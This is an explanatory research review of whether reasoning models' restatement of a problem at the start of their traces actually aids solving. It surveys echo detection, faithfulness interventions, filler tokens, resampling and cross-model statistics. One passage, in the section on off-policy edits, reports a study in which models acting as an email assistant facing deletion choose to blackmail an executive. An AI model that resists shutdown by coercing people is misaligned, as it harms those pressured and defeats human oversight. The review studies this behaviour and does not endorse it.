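# Problem restatement in reasoning models: working mechanism or habit of style

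## What does it mean for a model to restate a problem before solving it?

A language model restates a problem when it repeats or rephrases the question it has to answer. This is most noticeable in reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. The trace very often opens by restating the question. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) detected such an opening in 71–86% of the traces that three open models wrote for a set of school arithmetic problems. The models do this without being told to. It is much less clear whether restatement helps them reach right answers or is merely how their traces tend to begin.

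*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) includes a good example of restatement, a full trace from DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025 with its traces open to view. In the problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white, and the question is how many bolts that makes altogether. The trace begins "Okay, so I've got this math problem here" and then copies both sentences of the problem word for word, in quotation marks. A few lines later, after "First, let me parse the problem", it repeats the same facts with one verb changed and then gives the goal, the total for both colours. The arithmetic starts only after that, with half of 2 being 1, and 2 plus 1 being 3.

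The trace continues for several more paragraphs. It repeats the sum, then raises the possibility that "half that much" means half of something other than the blue fiber. After "Let me reread the problem", it repeats the problem's first sentence verbatim. The answer stays at 3. The phrase "half that much" appears nine times in the trace, and the reply to the user that follows begins by restating the problem again.

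Marjanović and colleagues divide R1's traces into stages. The first, "problem definition", typically ends with words such as "I need to find". R1 then makes a first full attempt at the solution, often goes through some "reconstruction cycles" that revisit an earlier assumption, and ends with a final decision. In the robe trace, the word-for-word copy belongs to the problem definition stage, and the rereading belongs to a reconstruction cycle, after R1 had already written the answer.

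### Models, traces and training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones, in both the question and the model's own output. A restatement in the trace could therefore affect the sentences that follow it. Information moves between tokens through attention, which in these models is causal, meaning that each token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. The model processes the first words of a question without access to the last ones. A copy in the trace comes after the whole question, so every token in the copy can draw on all of it, which is one reason to suspect that restating the question might help.

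Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Prompting a model to think step by step often elicits intermediate steps, and researchers call both the technique and the resulting text chain of thought. Reasoning models write such chains by default because of further training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a form of this training called outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 traces for each training question, and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes each trace more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the others in its group. Trace i, with reward rᵢ, gets the weight (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation. A second reward checks only the format, for instance that the reasoning sits between the prescribed tags. Neither reward distinguishes the sentences that contributed to a correct answer from those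 that didn't.

DeepSeek applied this procedure directly to a base model and obtained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The better-known R1 also went through rounds of supervised training on example traces. The company then made several smaller models by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's traces. A distilled model may repeat the question only because the model it imitates did. Hao and colleagues took most of their attention measurements on one of these distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

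Research on restatement often uses two collections of problems. GSM8K holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems, including the robe problem. MATH holds 12,500 competition problems in algebra, geometry, number theory, probability and other topics, each with a worked solution, and many studies use a 500-problem subset called MATH-500. Both collections are easy for the strongest models of 2026, but they remain convenient for studying restatement because most of the questions are short and a program can check the answers.

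### Copying, selecting, recasting, rereading

A restatement here is any passage of the trace that repeats or rephrases the question. An echo is a restatement at the start of the trace, word for word or closely paraphrased. These labels cover behaviours that could have quite different effects, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

The robe trace opens by repeating the question word for word. The copy adds no information, so if it helps, the benefit must come from its position or from the extra computation of generating more tokens.

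A paraphrase usually also selects which details to include. Hao and colleagues show a trace on a problem about a cylindrical can, where the opening names the unknown, the radius, and describes the area of the label as "a quadratic expression" before mentioning the height. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) has a category called "Problem Restatement" for reasoning sentences that paraphrase or summarise the task without yet computing anything. Its example condenses a medical case into a line about a 31-year-old woman with diabetes and a wound on her foot. Selecting details can direct later steps to what matters, but it can also lose information.

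In one of the traces that DeepSeek-AI used as training data, the opening paraphrase leaves out a minor condition of the problem. For each positive integer n, the problem defines Sₙ as the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n, where the aₖ are positive numbers that add up to 17. Exactly one n makes Sₙ an integer, and the task is to find it. The paraphrase keeps the sum, the 17 and the requirement that the aₖ be positive, but drops the word "unique". The omission does no harm here. At the end of the trace, after finding n = 12, the model returns to the question, restores the missing condition and accepts 12 partly because of it.

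In between, the same trace reformulates the problem. In this report, a reformulation is a change in how a problem is represented that leaves the task unchanged. The trace treats each square root as the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs 2k − 1 and aₖ. The sum is then the length of a path of n slanted segments, which covers 17 units horizontally and 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² units vertically. The shortest path is a straight line, so Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). For this to equal an integer m, the product (m − n²)(m + n²) must be 289, or 17², so minimising a sum of square roots has become a problem of factoring 289. The two factors are positive and unequal, so they are 1 and 289, and n² = 144.

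The model mentions the straight-line picture but then drops it and derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers, a calculus method for finding a minimum under a constraint. So even an apt reformulation can appear in a trace without leading to the solution, at least as far as the written steps show.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, define reformulation strictly. A legal rewrite must preserve the problem's meaning, constraints, goal, required answer form and set of correct answers, and it must not add intermediate results that amount to solving the problem. In one of their cases, GPT-4o-mini wrongly judged a logical argument valid as originally worded, but correctly judged it invalid when the premises were written in explicit symbols. However, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the input before the model began, so their result concerns how a good restatement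 can help a solver, not how often models write good ones for themselves. By their definition, the opening of the robe trace does not reformulate the problem, although Marjanović and colleagues use the verb "reformulate" to describe the problem-definition stage.

In practice, repeating a problem is fairly easy to distinguish from drawing inferences from it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, labelled every sentence of a large set of model responses with one of eight functions, most of them taken from Alan Schoenfeld's studies of people who thought aloud while solving mathematics problems. A sentence is labelled "Read" if it restates the given facts or the goal without inferring anything, and "Analyze" if it deduces a relationship from those facts. In a test set of 7,067 sentences, human annotators labelled 289 as Read, and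 GPT-5 gave the same label to 259 of those 289.

But Read also includes returns to the question later in the trace, so a count of such sentences mixes echoes with re-reading. An echo comes before all the work, so it can shape the steps that follow but has nothing yet to correct. Re-reading happens after some work has been done and can expose a mistake in it. The well-known case is a DeepSeek-R1-Zero trace on a problem that asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The trace had reached a fourth-degree equation by squaring when it broke off with "Wait, wait", wrote out the original equation again and restarted from there.

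An example from Hao and colleagues shows that an output labelled as having no echo can still restate the problem. Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the question is how many different pairs he can choose. A model that they had fine-tuned to echo copied the question, listed the key details and correctly counted 7. The base model answered 12 in the output labelled as having no echo, yet the second sentence of that output correctly lists all of Tom's marbles, including the "three identical yellow marbles". The model went wrong afterwards, when it counted the yellow marbles as three different ones in pairs with other colours and ruled out a yellow pair altogether. Since the two models also differ in their training, the comparison illustrates echoing but gives little evidence of its effect.

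### Working mechanism or habit

Teachers have long told people to restate problems. In *How to Solve It* (1945), George Polya's questions for devising a plan include "Could you restate the problem?" and "Could you restate it still differently?" Here he means reformulation, or changing the problem until the solver sees a method. Elsewhere in the book, he has the teacher ask the student to repeat the problem statement to check that the student has understood the words. Later work in psychology, which Zhang and colleagues draw on, found that two versions of the same puzzle can differ substantially in difficulty for people.

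Models don't necessarily restate problems for the same reasons people do. A student who can state a problem fluently has probably understood it, but a language model can copy a sentence without understanding it. A student may also forget the question, whereas a model's input contains it throughout. Models also learn from text that people wrote, some of which developers then select or edit. Marjanović and colleagues caution that R1's human-like patterns may owe much to data curation and supervised training. A model could therefore have learned to restate problems, as Polya advised, whether or not doing so helps it.

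A restatement is a working mechanism if its content changes the later computation in a way that improves the answers, and a habit of style if the answers would be as good without it. These definitions do not depend on any resemblance between models and people.

That definition refers to the echo's content because an echo also makes the trace longer. If the same number of meaningless tokens would raise accuracy just as much, the restatement itself isn't what helps. The definition also requires an improvement because a model can use an echo without needing it. For example, a later step might take the number 2 from the echo, but take it from the question if the echo were removed. The echo would then count as a habit because it made no difference to the answer.

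Hao and colleagues ask whether the echo is "a superfluous artifact of the training process" or has a function in reasoning. This question conflates where the behaviour came from with what it does now. An accident of training can turn out to be useful, and a behaviour that reinforcement learning once favoured can persist after it stops helping.

Restating the problem may help in some cases and not in others. R1 probably didn't need a verbatim copy of the robe problem to add 1 and 2, but a copy may help when a problem has a dozen interacting conditions. A small distilled model may also depend on a copy that a large model could do without. An average over a whole benchmark can hide these differences. Reading the traces won't reveal them either, because the robe trace would look the same whether or not its first lines affected the answer. Finding out requires removing the copy, or replacing it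 with something else, and seeing what happens to the answer.

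## How could an experiment tell a working mechanism from a habit?

Removing or replacing the copy is informative only if different explanations for the copy imply different results. There are four main explanations, and they can overlap.

### Four explanations

The copy may help by re-encoding the question. Because attention is causal, a model first processes "2 bolts of blue fiber" in the robe problem without access to the later words that ask for a total. When it processes the same phrase in the copy, it can take those words into account, and later steps can use the resulting representation. If so, any faithful copy should help, and it should help most when the end of a question changes what matters at the beginning.

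A restatement may instead settle how the model interprets the problem. Partway through the robe trace, R1 raised the possibility that "half that much" referred to something other than the blue fiber. An opening such as "the white fiber is half of 2 bolts" would settle this before any arithmetic, and every later token would depend on it. If so, a word-for-word copy should help little, because it leaves the ambiguity in place, and a restatement that settles on the wrong reading should do harm.

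The copy might instead help by giving the model extra computation, regardless of its wording. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so more tokens between question and answer give it more positions at which to compute and store results that later tokens can use through attention. In that case, a row of dots would work as well as a copy.

The copy may instead be a habit of style. The model may have learned from its training data, or from another model's traces, that solutions begin this way. If so, its answers would be just as good without the copy.

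Re-encoding or interpretation would make the restatement a working mechanism. Extra computation wouldn't, because it doesn't depend on the content.

### Six tests and their predictions

| Test | Re-encoding | Fixed interpretation | Extra computation | Inherited style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the restatement and let the model continue | Accuracy falls, mostly on long or intricate questions | Answers scatter across the possible readings of ambiguous questions | Accuracy falls as much as after deleting any text of that length | No change |
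| Replace it with filler tokens | Accuracy falls, unless the filler positions take in the question themselves | Accuracy falls on ambiguous questions | No change | No change |
| Corrupt one fact in it | Answers often follow the corrupted copy | Answers often follow the corrupted copy | No change | No change |
| Block attention to it | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls, unless later text repeats the chosen reading | Accuracy falls if the model stored useful results there | No change |
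| Resample the trace from that point | Openings that don't restate the question do worse | Openings with a different reading lead to different answers | Openings of equal length do equally well | No change |
| Train matched models with and without it | The echoing model does better, even than one trained with filler | The echoing model does better, mostly on ambiguous questions | The echoing model does better, but no better than one trained with filler | No difference |

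No single test separates all four explanations. Deleting the restatement can show that it matters, but an experimenter has to replace it with filler to tell whether the words or the number of tokens matter. Corrupting a number in the restatement doesn't distinguish re-encoding from interpretation, but an experimenter could do so by comparing a word-for-word copy with a paraphrase on questions that have two plausible readings. If restatement works by re-encoding, both should help, but if it works by interpretation, only the paraphrase should.

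### Changing one number in the robe problem

The robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white, so the answer is 3. Suppose an experimenter changes the 2 in the model's echo of the question to 4, leaves the question itself alone and lets the model continue. If the model takes the number from the echo, it calculates 4 + 2 = 6. If it takes the number from the question, it calculates 2 + 1 = 3. It could also use both numbers, getting 4 + 1 = 5 if it takes the blue from the echo and halves the question's number for the white, or 2 + 2 = 4 if it does the reverse.

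An answer of 6 shows that the model used the copy, but not that it needed it. The test measures influence, not benefit.

An answer of 3 is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the copy and used the question, or it may have registered the 4, compared it with the question and corrected it. Such corrections are common in reasoning models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to the traces of nine models and had each model continue its own edited trace eight times. In most settings, the majority of continuations still reached the right answer. After one false statement about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, the model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the problem's wording and set up the correct equation. The inserted text clearly affected the reasoning,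 even though the model recovered.

The trace may show such a correction, but a model could also make one silently. The experimenter could learn more by blocking attention to the question from every token after the echo. If the model then answers 6, it has relied on the copy. If it still answers 3, it may have received the original number through the echo's internal representations, because the echo's tokens could attend to the question despite the edit to their text. That would be a sign of re-encoding, provided the model hadn't memorised the answer. GSM8K is public, so the experimenter should use new numbers. The experimenter should also change an irrelevant detail of the echo, such as the colour of the fiber, to find out how much any edit disturbs the model.

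### Where the tests come from

Several of these tests began as ways to study faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tasks and cut its chains of thought short, added mistakes to them, paraphrased them, or replaced them with strings of dots. The original chains averaged only four sentences.

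One of their examples is very close to the robe test. The question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. Another model changed 24% to 20% in the sentence that repeated the second figure. The original model then used the altered copy, calculating 20% of 30% to get 6%. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The example also shows why a corruption test works better with free answers, since a list of options can hide what the model calculated.

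The written reasoning often influenced the answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on any other task except algebra, yet reasoning raised accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a text, reasoning also influenced the answers but lowered accuracy by almost 5 points. A restatement could likewise change a model's answers without making them more accurate.

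These four tests don't always agree. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies them all to languages with different amounts of training text. On knowledge questions, adding mistakes and paraphrasing both indicated more faithful reasoning in languages with less text, under all three of its metrics. The filler test gave a significant result under only one. A conclusion about restatement based on one test and one metric would therefore be fragile.

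Lanham and colleagues found that filler tokens such as dots didn't improve accuracy and slightly lowered it on some tasks, possibly because such strings were rare in the model's training data. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) later showed that models can learn to use filler for computation. A small model was trained to judge whether any three items in a list of digit groups add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. With lists of 12 items, accuracy was 66% without filler, which is near chance, and 100% with it. The model can use each dot to add one pair of items, and its next layer can look for a third item that brings the sum to zero. This works because the sums don't depend on one another. Filler doesn't replace written steps when each step needs the result of the previous one.

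Pfau and colleagues count repeating the question as a possible form of filler, and one of their tasks imitates it. The model reads a list of disguised numbers, then a token that gives the key to the disguise, and has to count the pairs that sum to zero. Because the key comes last, the model can't do much with the list on first reading. Repeating the disguised list after the key as filler raised the best accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%, close to the 95.1% for written-out reasoning. This fits both re-encoding and extra computation, since the model has already read the key when it sees the numbers again. In the digit-group task, though, the model learned to use filler only when its training data also included worked solutions that split into independent steps.

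By 2026, large models no longer needed such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed meaningless filler tokens between the question and the answer, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. Filler also raised accuracy from 31% to 46% in Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model whose written reasoning they suppressed. Dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains, but scrambled sequences did about 10 points worse on a task that combined a recalled fact with an addition. Filler is therefore not an inert control, and its form matters somewhat.

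The model may even use filler tokens to re-encode the question. At one layer of DeepSeek V3, adding filler cut the answer position's attention to the question from 15.8% to 3–4%. Much of the attention moved away from the question went to the filler tokens, which attended to the question. Brauer and colleagues also replaced the internal states at the filler positions with those from another problem. This made the other problem's answer much more likely, so the model was using what those positions held. Filler placed before the question gave no gain.

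If an echo of the question and a row of dots work equally well, the question's words don't need to appear again, but the model may still be processing the question a second time. Extra computation may also not explain much in a long trace. The gains from filler came from models that wrote no reasoning, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens after its echo, and those provide extra computation anyway.

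### Text the model would not have written

Most edits to a reasoning trace add text that the model didn't write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written it at that point, and on-policy if it would. They compared the two in scenarios where a model works as a company's email assistant, learns that the company plans to wipe it, and can blackmail the executive responsible. Inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern, or similar sentences from other traces, barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences of the same kind that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

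Those are decisions about conduct, and the difference may be smaller in mathematics. But the same problem arises when an experimenter changes a number in an echo. Models probably rarely miscopy short questions, and a model may discard the changed number because it fits badly with everything else.

Deleting the echo can also make it seem useful when it isn't. A model trained on traces that nearly all open with an echo may do worse without one simply because the opening is unfamiliar. Hao and colleagues found that their model assigned a lower probability to the rest of a trace when they removed the echo, but we would expect that result whether the echo was useful or only habitual.

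Resampling gets around this by having the model write the alternatives. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace just before a sentence Sᵢ and let the model continue 100 times. They keep the continuations in which the new sentence, Tᵢ, differs in meaning from Sᵢ, and compare their final answers with those from 100 continuations that retain Sᵢ:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

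Here A is the final answer when the trace retains Sᵢ, and A′ is the answer when it doesn't. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions of answers are, and is zero if they are identical. It is never negative, so a high score means that the answers changed, whether for better or worse. A study of restatement would need to report accuracy as well.

Resampling is also a better way to test a restatement than Lanham and colleagues' truncation test. Stopping a trace right after the restatement forces the model to answer before it has worked on the problem, so a restatement that would have helped later may appear useless.

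Even so, a restatement can reappear after it is removed. R1's robe trace restates the problem several times, so a version without the opening copy might still contain the others. Macar and colleagues therefore resample whenever similar content reappears, until it stays out of the trace. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds this takes. But traces that never return to the question may be unusual in other ways, for instance because the problem was easy for the model on that attempt.

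Bogdan and colleagues leave a sentence in the text but block all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer, and measure how the model's predictions change. This is better evidence than attention weights alone, because a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the result. But in normal use a model can attend to every earlier sentence, so the block itself could cause disruption. The researchers checked the method against resampling and found modest positive agreement, with an average rank correlation of 0.20.

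### Difficulty, length and cues to re-check

An experimenter can compare traces that happen to contain an echo with traces that don't, without editing either, but the two groups may contain different problems. Hao and colleagues found that their model was right more often when it echoed, but they note that they didn't match the groups for difficulty. If a model tends to skip the echo when a question is confusing, echoes will appear more often with right answers even if they don't cause them. Comparing many samples of the same question removes this particular difference.

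The choice of problems also limits what a test can find. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all their models had solved. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which corrupts single steps and tracks the model's internal states, also keeps only samples with correct final answers. This is reasonable for measuring damage, but restating the problem can hardly improve accuracy on problems the model already gets right. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten competition problems that their model solved 25–75% of the time, so that a sentence could raise or lower accuracy.

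Trace length is hard to hold constant because editing a trace changes how much the model writes afterwards. Von Recum and colleagues inserted an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph into traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model Hao and colleagues used for most of their measurements. The traces grew by 57%, not counting the inserted paragraph. Ordinary prose of matched length therefore works poorly as neutral filler.

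Paraphrasing had the opposite effect, shortening that model's traces by 61%. It also reduced accuracy more consistently across the models than any other edit. The paraphrases kept the meaning but removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the more confident tone. About 15% of sentences in unedited traces expressed doubt, compared with under 8% after a paraphrase. Lanham and colleagues had found that rewording had almost no effect, perhaps because their four-sentence chains contained little self-correction. A researcher who rewords an echo should therefore check that its tone stays the same.

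Some phrases that introduce a restatement also prompt the model to check its work. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after their edits to reasoning traces. When the edit was an unrelated line of reasoning early in the trace, the share of problems on which most continuations succeeded rose by more than 20 percentage points. After an ordinary wrong step, the share rose by less than 1 point. Hao and colleagues' experiment with reinserted echoes uses the cue "look back at the question again", so any benefit could come partly from the cue rather than the restatement. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give one group of traces only the cue, another only the restatement, and a third both.

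Training matched models avoids the need to edit traces during the test, because each model writes its own. Hao and colleagues built two training sets from the same solutions, one with an opening echo and one without. But the solutions with echoes averaged 175 tokens and the others 136, so the sets also differ in length. They may also differ in how much the later reasoning repeats the question, because the editing model was told to repeat key parts of it throughout when inserting echoes. A third set with about 39 filler tokens in place of the echo would control for length. But training on echoes might still improve the model's reasoning in general, even if writing an echo doesn't help it answer a new question. Suppressing the echo in the trained model would test for this, although that edit would again be off-policy.

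## How often do models restate the problem, and at what length?

Open reasoning models begin most of their traces on school arithmetic with an echo of the problem, but estimates of the echo's length differ severalfold. On hard problems, all restatement together makes up only a few percent of what the models write. Before deleting an echo, an experimenter has to decide whether a trace contains one and where it ends, and finding the end is much harder than detecting the echo.

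### Detecting an echo from 32 words

Hao and colleagues trained their echo detector on a public collection of traces distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 labeled which traces began by repeating or paraphrasing the question, and a manual check of 200 annotations agreed with the final labels in over 96% of cases. The researchers then converted each question and the first 32 words of its trace into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They trained a small neural network to predict from each pair of embeddings whether the trace opened with an echo. It was correct on 91.2% of traces not used in training.

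This detector found echoes of the problem in 71–86% of traces from three open models on GSM8K. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the count was 985 of 1,319 traces, or 75%.

The true figures may be somewhat higher. The detector's published accuracy, precision and recall together imply that it catches about 91% of real echoes and raises a false alarm on about 8% of traces without one. We can correct for both kinds of error:

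true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the same error rates hold on GSM8K, the range becomes roughly 76–94%. But false alarms could be more common there, because an embedding mostly captures a passage's topic. A trace that starts calculating with bolts of blue fiber without restating the question still shares its topic.

Other researchers found the same behaviour without looking for it. In *TRACES* (2026), a language model was given reasoning traces split into steps and asked to suggest names for the types of step, without a predefined list. "Problem Identification/Re-Statement" was one of the recurring labels. The matching category in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* has stock openings such as "Okay, so I need to figure out" and "I have this problem".

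### Where the echo ends

In the robe trace, the detector's window covers only the first 32 words, which are a short introduction, the 22-word question and "Hmm, let". With a longer question, the window would end before the copy was complete.

Yet when Hao and colleagues removed echoes from the GSM8K traces, they cut an average of 219 tokens, or about 165 words at three words to every four tokens. In the robe trace, a cut that long would remove the copy, a remark about not being confident with such problems, a second restatement and the goal. It would also remove the question "half that much of what?" and its answer, half the blue fiber, and would end partway through the sentence that halves 2 to get 1. So the removed "echo" can include both the interpretation of the problem and the start of the solution.

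How they located the end of the echo makes this likely. They trained the detector only on openings, but counted an echo as starting when the detector's output passes 0.6 and ending only when it falls below 0.15. They acknowledge that the detector is "a binary EOP detector rather than a span localizer" (EOP, or Echo of Prompt, is their name for the echo). To remove echoes from training data, they instead had gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, find the passage. In that data, the version with echoes is only 39 tokens longer on average.

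The distribution of lengths is also suspicious. Most of the cuts are between 200 and 240 tokens long, but real copies should vary in length with the question. The average of 219 tokens also covers all 1,319 traces, including the 334 in which the detector found no echo. If the researchers had cut nothing from those, the other 985 cuts would have to average about 294 tokens, which is above that range. They seem to have removed a similar amount from nearly every trace, whether or not it began with an echo, so 219 tokens is a poor estimate of how long echoes are.

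The problem-definition stage, as Marjanović and colleagues define it, ends at a different point, about 100 words into the robe trace, with "I need to find the total number of bolts needed for both." So depending on the method, the same opening contains a 22-word copy, a problem definition of about 100 words, or an "echo" of about 165 words.

### Counting every sentence that restates

Li and colleagues' scheme, ThinkARM, avoids the problem of boundaries by labelling each sentence separately. Fifteen models produced 410,991 sentences while solving 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. GPT-5 then gave each sentence one of eight labels, using a guidebook, the question and the preceding sentences.

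The guidebook uses the label Read only for restating without inferring anything. Introducing symbols counts as Analyze, so turning "half that much white fiber" into an equation would probably not count as Read. "Wait" alone counts as Monitor, the label for brief pauses and hesitation, but "Wait, the problem says..." counts as Read. The Read total therefore includes re-reading but leaves out most reformulation.

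GPT-5's occasional errors with the Read label should hardly affect the totals. In the human-labelled test set, it marked 295 sentences as Read, six more than the annotators did.

The seven reasoning models with open traces used between 300 and 415 tokens per response on Read. Four of the five ordinary models used between 41 and 64, and the fifth, Qwen-3-32B with its thinking mode switched off, used 182. Ordinary models therefore also restate the problem, but reasoning models do so at much greater length.

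Comparing related models gives a better idea of what changes with reasoning. Qwen-3-32B has two modes, and Phi-4-Reasoning is Phi-4 with further training. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) adds two more pairs by using Qwen-2.5-32B as the baseline for the reasoning models QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. All the counts below come from Li and colleagues.

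| Ordinary → reasoning | Read tokens | All tokens | Read share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 → Phi-4-Reasoning | 64 → 415 | 1,316 → 9,957 | 4.87% → 4.16% |
| Qwen-3-32B, thinking off → on | 182 → 372 | 2,649 → 12,931 | 6.87% → 2.88% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 41 → 378 | 700 → 12,504 | 5.85% → 3.03% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 41 → 300 | 700 → 9,598 | 5.85% → 3.12% |

In every pair, the reasoning model writes more restatement, but restatement makes up a smaller share of its response. Most of the extra text is something else. Phi-4-Reasoning writes 6.5 times as many Read tokens as Phi-4, but its responses are 7.6 times as long. Turning thinking on doubles Qwen-3-32B's Read tokens but makes its responses almost five times as long.

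The counts for reasoning models cover both the trace and the reply to the user, and the reply may restate the problem again, as R1's did for the robe problem. If Qwen-3-32B's replies after thinking restate the problem as fully as its answers without thinking do, they account for 182 of the 372 tokens, and the trace for only about 190.

It is also unclear how much of this text is an echo. The reasoning models write several times as many Read tokens as ordinary models do for the same problems, which suggests that they return to the question repeatedly rather than just copying it more fully at the start. Li and colleagues report that Read "drops sharply after the beginning", but they measure this by dividing each response into 25 equal parts. For DeepSeek-R1, one part is about 370 tokens, which is more than the average number of Read tokens in a whole response, so a restatement 300 tokens into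 the trace could fall in the same part as the opening sentence.

### Why easier problems raise the share

Li and colleagues also labelled four models' responses to 50 GSM8K problems. Read made up a larger share of each model's responses than it had on the olympiad problems.

| Model | Omni-MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.47% | 21.82% |
| Qwen-3-32B, thinking on | 2.88% | 6.53% |
| Qwen-3-32B, thinking off | 6.87% | 21.94% |
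| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.63% | 14.81% |

The main reason is probably that the length of a restatement depends on the question, while the length of the remaining work depends on its difficulty. An easy problem may take as many words to state as a hard one, but it needs far fewer steps. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 321 Read tokens in responses of 9,250 tokens. The same 321 tokens would make up 21.8% of a response of about 1,470 tokens. R1 could therefore reach its GSM8K share without restating anything more often, simply by solving the problems faster. (Training that penalises long responses can raise the share in the same way.)

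For an earlier study, *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers had people label DeepSeek-R1's responses to 38 questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. In the part they set aside for testing automatic labels, about 12% of sentences were Read. This falls between the results for GSM8K and olympiad problems, roughly as we would expect from the difficulty of SAT mathematics, although a share of sentences isn't strictly comparable with a share of tokens. Topic matters much less than difficulty. Across seven areas of Omni-MATH, from number theory to geometry, the average Read share varies only between 2.9% and 3.4%.

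Much of the gap between the two reasoning models' Read shares on GSM8K arises because Qwen-3-32B uses 55.89% of its tokens for Verify, the label for checking results, while R1 uses 8.19%. Excluding Verify tokens narrows the gap but does not close it. Read then makes up about 15% of Qwen's tokens and 24% of R1's.

Marjanović and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared tasks instead of difficulty levels. They divided 400 of R1's traces into stages, using 100 traces from each of four tasks: mathematics, questions about a supplied context that may be misleading, grammatically confusing sentences and harmful requests. GPT-4o labelled the stages, and the researchers inspected the labels. Total length varied greatly between tasks, but the problem-definition stage was about equally long in all four. Most of the difference came from the later cycles in which R1 reconsiders its answer.

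R1 thus seems to use a roughly fixed amount of text to set up a problem, which is evidence against the idea that it restates more when a task demands more thought. The text may still be useful, since a short restatement could be enough to establish the goal for a trace of any length.

### Differences between model families

Four of the seven open reasoning models in the ThinkARM comparison are DeepSeek-R1 and models distilled from it. Their Read shares are similar, between 3.1% and 4.2%, but these are not independent evidence, so models from other developers are more informative.

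Marjanović and colleagues later examined Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large reasoning model from Alibaba, and gpt-oss-120B on MATH-500. Qwen3 wrote even longer traces than R1 but divided them between the stages in similar proportions. The traces from gpt-oss were much shorter and lacked the cycles of reconsideration. In their example, the problem is to find f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0) for f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2). The gpt-oss output copies the formula but never writes out the question. It adds one line about evaluating the formula at the three given points and calculates 2 + 5/3 + 1 = 14/3. The aligned equations and boxed result look more like a finished reply than working notes, so the example may not be typical of the model's traces.

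The original solutions that gpt-oss wrote for Hao and colleagues' training data were also brief, averaging 136 tokens without an opening echo. The passage that the researchers removed as an echo from the distilled Llama model's traces was longer than these complete solutions.

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this picture of gpt-oss. The researchers divided 1,260 traces from five models into small steps and labelled the steps and the relations between them, such as inference, verification or restatement. For each model, they measured how often each combination of two step types and a relation occurred. The reasoning models R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120B resembled one another more than the ordinary models resembled one another. On a measure that is zero when two models' distributions match exactly, the difference was 0.010 between R1 and QwQ and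 0.083 between the ordinary models they came from.

But this measure compares proportions, so a short trace can match a long one. It also combines every kind of relation, so gpt-oss could resemble R1 overall and still restate its questions less. Lee and colleagues use the label Restatement both when a model echoes or returns to the question and when it repeats one of its own earlier steps.

### What outsiders can observe

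All these figures for traces come from models whose developers publish the reasoning. OpenAI withheld the traces of o1, its first reasoning model, and both OpenAI and Anthropic hide the traces of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026). Access can also vary within a model family. Marjanović and colleagues described the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 as accessible, whereas Li and colleagues had only the final responses of Gemini-2.5-Flash.

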